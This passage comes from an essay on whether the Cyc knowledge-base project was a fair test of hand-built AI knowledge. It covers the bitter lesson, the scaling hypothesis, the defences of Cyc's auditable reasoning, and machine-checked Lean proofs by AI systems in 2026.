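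Hanson, who defended Cyc, was closer to right about computing power, however. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which is close to what Sutton would say in 2019. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more, and guessed that a mind of about human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008. He was right about Cyc, but for reasons that had little to do with the bitter lesson.

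In 2015 the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis pointed out a year later that Domingos sees little value in any knowledge-based method. But in Davis's experience, many specialists in knowledge representation more or less agreed with Domingos about Cyc.

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), by Chaudhri, Baru and 30 colleagues, says that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists in AI". Michael Witbrock, formerly a senior colleague of Lenat's at Cycorp, co-wrote the paper.

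### The scaling hypothesis

Cyc was thus notorious four years before "The Bitter Lesson" appeared. GPT-3 then gave people a system to compare it with. In the essay on GPT-3, Gwern set out the scaling hypothesis, the claim that networks of simple units gain broad new abilities mainly by being made larger and trained on more data with more computation. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that researchers need only find one design that scales and keep enlarging it, and that increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

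Gwern explains how a program could get common sense merely by predicting text. We can measure its errors in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would still need to ask to identify the next character. By Gwern's illustrative figures, a random guesser needs eight bits. Knowing which letters are common lowers this to about five, and knowing which words exist lowers it to three or four. At about two bits, the program's sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits.

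On this view, a good model falls short of a person largely because it knows less about the world. The model has to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, and that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. Learning each such fact improves its average prediction very little. For example, choosing "she" over "he" for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character. But once a network has learned the easier things, only improvements like these are left. Memorising every example would take up far too much of the network's capacity, so with enough text the most compact solution is to learn whatever the examples have in common.

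Lenat called these facts the white space in documents. If Gwern is right, they affect which words come next even when authors leave them out, and a program that predicts the words well enough can recover the facts.

Gwern had long doubted that scaling up text prediction would produce intelligence, because it might have required more text than exists or networks too large to build. GPT-3 changed Gwern's view because its errors fell about as much as expected from the trend in smaller models, and it could take on new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This is good evidence that scale brings new abilities, but one family of models could not show that intelligence requires only scale.

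The essay also includes a story from about 1981, when Geoffrey Hinton came to Berkeley to talk about neural networks. Peter Norvig, who later co-wrote the leading AI textbook, was a graduate student there. He and some fellow students built a network and gave it a real problem, but it ran overnight and through another day without settling on an answer, so they went back to their knowledge-based systems. Gwern calculated that a graphics chip of 2020 could have done the same computation in about 0.8 milliseconds. When Lenat chose in 1984 to write knowledge by hand, nobody had the computing power to try neural networks at anything like the scale they needed to succeed.

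Gwern mentions the bitter lesson several times, usually alongside the scaling hypothesis, but never mentions Sutton, Lenat or Cyc. Liu declares in the obituary that Lenat's quest "has failed", but doesn't discuss Sutton either. The words "bitter lesson" occur there only in the title of an article Liu cites about ABBYY, a software company that Liu describes as almost a twin of Cycorp. In the 1990s ABBYY began building a translation system around a hand-made universal language of concepts, and it spent more than $80 million on this. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it could not compete with Google, whose system learned to translate from statistics.

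ABBYY fits Sutton's pattern better than Cyc does. Both companies were trying to translate the same languages, so anyone could compare their results.

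## Was Cyc a fair test? The defences and the replies

### Money and people

Cyc's defenders accept much of this record but doubt that it proves much about hand-built knowledge, because hardly anyone else tried to build it on this scale. Marvin Minsky complained in 2003 that the field had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" and treated Cyc as the one project worth mentioning. In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus wrote that others had thought deeply about how symbolic AI might work, but Lenat was "the first to try really hard to make it actually work". He judged Cyc an experiment that "never fully gelled", rather than a success or a failure. He credited Lenat with choosing a problem that AI still has to solve, common sense, though Lenat did not solve it himself.

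The effort was also small by current standards. Cyc cost about $200 million over four decades, while Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* puts a single training run for a leading neural network at about $100 million. Cycorp could not spend all its money on common sense, either. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go.

But Cyc did get the labour that Lenat had asked for. In 1986 he estimated that it would take at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that, and by 2017 his team had put in about 2,000. A larger team might not have helped. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried bigger teams, total productivity generally fell, because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer.

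Volunteers were the other possibility. Cycorp released a free subset called OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. From 2005 it also ran an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, false or meaningless, but Liu found no figure for how much knowledge the game produced. Wikipedia, which also began in 2001, easily attracted unpaid contributors, but writing a sentence for it takes no special training. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported in 2010 that just choosing the right context for a Cyc assertion could take a trained specialist several minutes.

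Cyc's defenders have a slightly stronger argument about the size of the knowledge base. Cyc passed Lenat's 1991 threshold of 10 million three times over and still did not learn by reading, so that forecast was wrong. It never reached his later figure of 100 million, though, so nobody has tested whether that would have been enough. But if supporters can raise the threshold that far, almost no result could refute the theory unless they also say what should improve as the knowledge base grows.

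Somebody could still run the test by adding the missing 70 million assertions, which would cost about $490 million at Cyc's average of $7 each, or about $49 million at the lower price of recent years. Investors have put sums like these into neural networks but not into Cyc. One reason is that developers of language models could measure how much errors fell with each larger model, and so estimate what more money would buy. Cycorp could not show a similar trend, so its small budget was partly a consequence of its results.

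Neural network researchers also had little to show investors in 1984, but the computation they needed later became enormously cheaper. Cyc depended mainly on skilled labour, which Liu estimates cost Cycorp about $100,000 per person-year throughout the company's existence, so Cyc could gain much less from waiting.

### Reasoning that a user can audit

Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc on the different grounds that it could show how it reached an answer. The first of their 16 requirements for a trustworthy general AI was explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the system reaches its basic assumptions, and to learn where each of those came from. Cyc keeps a complete record of the steps and sources behind each argument. ChatGPT in 2023 had nothing equivalent. When a doctor asked it for the source of an unexpected answer, it cited a nonexistent article in a real journal and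 attributed it to people who had published there.

Lenat and Marcus also questioned ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*. It wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, but when asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. A logical system could infer that he does from two general rules: anyone who commits suicide dies, and the end of a play is part of the play. Somebody would first have to enter the plot and both rules, but the system would then give the same answer every time and could print the steps.

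Cyc could also weigh conflicting arguments. In another of their examples, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and Cyc is asked what language he mainly speaks at home. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, which is an argument for Spanish. If most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, that is an argument for Basque. There is also a weak argument against Basque, since few people anywhere speak it. Cyc has a rule that more specific arguments outrank more general ones, so it answers Basque, and it can list the arguments it rejected. Spanish is in fact the usual language in Vitoria, and a reader who knows this can see which premise to correct.

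Cycorp used this kind of reasoning in a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, for the US National Library of Medicine. Researchers had databases of patients' genomes and of the diseases that had brought them to hospital. Statistical methods found correlations between mutations and diseases, but the results were very noisy. Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and searched for a chain of causes that could explain it.

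In Lenat and Marcus's example, a mutation lies next to a gene whose protein can speed up a certain reaction. Some ten steps later, this interferes with the normal breakdown of bone, and the patient develops osteoporosis early. The chain also predicts that the patient will have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers can look up in the database. A bare correlation offers no such intermediate checks. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of Cyc's chains survived these checks, so it is hard to judge how much the method added.

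From about 2007 the clinic also used Cyc to search its heart surgery records. A doctor typed a phrase such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve", chose the intended meanings from Cyc's suggestions, and received the matching cases. Lenat said in 2019 that the system required about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in the knowledge base. If he was right, this is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge saved work on a specialised task. Cycorp does not appear to have published a comparison with a system that lacked that knowledge.

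Cyc also covered its costs. Marcus pointed out that it was still in business after 40 years, whereas Babylon Health, a medical AI company once worth about $2 billion, had just gone bankrupt after ten. Cycorp's clients included the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the bank Goldman Sachs and several parts of the US government. Between 2004 and 2008, Cycorp built and ran a Terrorism Knowledge Base with more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists and 700 groups.

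This is a respectable record for a small company, but it is not what Lenat set out to achieve. In 1995 he wrote that "the goal of a general artificial intelligence is in sight", and the 2023 paper still describes what a trustworthy *general* AI would need. In 1993 Guha and Lenat listed smarter spreadsheets and easier database access among Cyc's possible "mundane" uses in the short term. Liu observed that the known uses were still of this kind more than thirty years later, and that companies such as Oracle and IBM sell similar services. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker described the company as "the last surviving large expert system company".

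Anonymous accounts from people who say they worked at Cycorp suggest the same, though outsiders can't check them. One wrote that much of what Cyc did for clients came from algorithms that programmers had written for the job, and wondered whether a specialised system might do 90 per cent as well for half the effort. The same person said Cyc was very valuable to some clients, especially for tracing connections among large numbers of people. For example, Cyc could infer that Alice and Bob had probably met if they worked for different companies on teams that were collaborating at the time.

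Cyc's traceable reasoning was a real advantage over the language models of 2023, and some clients paid for it. But Lenat regarded traceable reasoning as one part of general intelligence, so it doesn't justify Cyc's failure to achieve the rest.

### Could language models write the assertions?

Some researchers think that Cyc's logic was sound and that the mistake was relying on people to write the assertions. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades, told Marcus that no other knowledge base captures as much of the range of human thought. If CycL is that good, perhaps a language model could write the assertions instead.

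Lenat and Marcus describe an early attempt in which the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL the question "Did you touch a blue object located in the capital of France" on a certain date. The result amazed them at first glance. On a closer look, they found that the translation had the date touching the blue object, nothing stood for "you", and several of the terms did not exist in CycL or had the wrong form. Still, they thought even a garbled draft might be easier for Cyc to work from than the English alone.

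They also proposed a way to train the model. Cyc can already turn its own assertions into stilted but readable English. It could give the model one of these sentences to translate into CycL, then correct the translation against the original assertion. Tens of millions of assertions would supply as many exercises, without anyone writing new ones. Cycorp does not appear to have published a trial of this method. After the obituary came out, Liu asked the company about its current size, leadership and benchmark results, among other things, and received no reply.

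Coppola (2026) uses this idea to answer "The Bitter Lesson" directly in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*. Coppola accepts Sutton's account of the history but argues that formal approaches to language lost because people had to write every rule and label every example. Language models can now do that work, Coppola argues, so formal knowledge can grow with computation too.

In Coppola's system, a language model first resolves the ambiguities in a sentence, such as which sense of a word applies. A grammar, which Coppola wrote with a language model's help, then converts the sentence into logic, and a network of weighted rules draws conclusions. The word "always" gives a rule a weight of 0.99, "usually" 0.9 and "sometimes" 0.5. From the rule that men are always mortal and the fact that Zeus is not mortal, the network can infer backwards that Zeus is not a man.

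The grammar handled all 33 test sentences correctly, and the network passed all 44 tests of inference. When language models had to produce the grammatical structure directly, they got only 12.4 per cent of the links between words right. These tests are far too small to support the argument. Coppola developed them over dozens of rounds of trying a case, watching it fail and fixing the system, so the perfect scores mean little. The test sentences also had their ambiguities removed before the grammar processed them. A version that runs without human help is only planned. The 2025 proposal by Chaudhri and colleagues for a new knowledge resource also sets out future work and doesn't test whether language models can do it.

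The design of Coppola's system suggests that representation was part of the problem, although Coppola writes that the problem was "never the representation". The system uses a restricted logic because inference in it is fast, whereas no program can settle every question in the full logic. Lenat chose a more expressive language, which Cyc's general theorem prover could not handle. In 2023 he disclosed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly turned it off about ten years earlier. Turning it off had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

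People also had to build Cyc's specialised reasoners. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often programmed the shortcut as a new reasoner. A language model that wrote perfect assertions would still leave this work to do, though models that write software could presumably take over some of it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but concluded that capturing the world takes frameworks "beyond logic alone".

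### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics is a much larger test of whether learned systems can write formal knowledge. The main tool is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows. Users can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already passed this check. Taylor explains that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

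Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena is the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem by a different route. The theorem was the last item on a list of 100 that had been a benchmark for formal proof for twenty years.

Four days later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, noted that OpenAI released a Lean proof with the announcement. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." In November, Buckmaster and two colleagues used AI heavily to prove that solutions of the related Euler equations can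 also break down in finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a Lean version of the proof.

These results count heavily against Lenat's view of learned systems. In 2023 he and Marcus wrote that chatbots were not so much inferring as "remembering and espousing", and they proposed that Cyc supply the multi-step inferences that language models lacked. The model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed a known proof, but it had to get every step exactly right. The results about fluids were new. Neither kind of work depended on a prior store of common sense like Cyc's.

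Explicit logic was still useful, though not in the way Lenat had planned. He wanted Cyc to find answers by reasoning from what people had entered. With Lean, a learned model can find the proof, and a logical checker that people designed accepts or rejects it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code, and later withdrew three because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three included Lean code. Lenat and Marcus had suggested that logic could serve as a sanity check on language models. That suggestion has held up much better than their doubts about whether the models could reason.

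Mathlib is also a store of formal knowledge, much of it written by hand, and it has been successful. It can keep growing because Lean checks each new proof, as Sutton's verification principle requires. No program can do the same for a commonsense claim such as "people love their children".

Lenat and Marcus conceded that logic can lead to errors when a chain of reasoning is long and each step is only usually true. If each step independently holds 95 per cent of the time, all the steps in a ten-step argument hold about 60 per cent of the time, and all the steps in a hundred-step argument hold 0.6 per cent of the time. A mathematical proof doesn't become less reliable like this as it gets longer, because each step is certain. Success with Lean is therefore poor evidence that a larger Cyc, even one written by a language model, would reason reliably about everyday life.

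Translation into Lean is a further difficulty, because Lean can confirm that code proves the statement written in it, but not that this is the statement somebody had in mind. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

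Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This claim is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. A mathematician can at least compare a theorem with its translation. Everyday sentences are usually less precise, and a new Cyc would need many millions of them.

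Even in mathematics, some specialists want to go slowly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are sympathetic to using AI to formalise the whole subject, but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage". Formalising common sense would be harder, because a person or a model would have to judge whether each assertion was true. People would again be too slow, and a model that could judge this reliably would already have much of the common sense the assertions were meant to provide.
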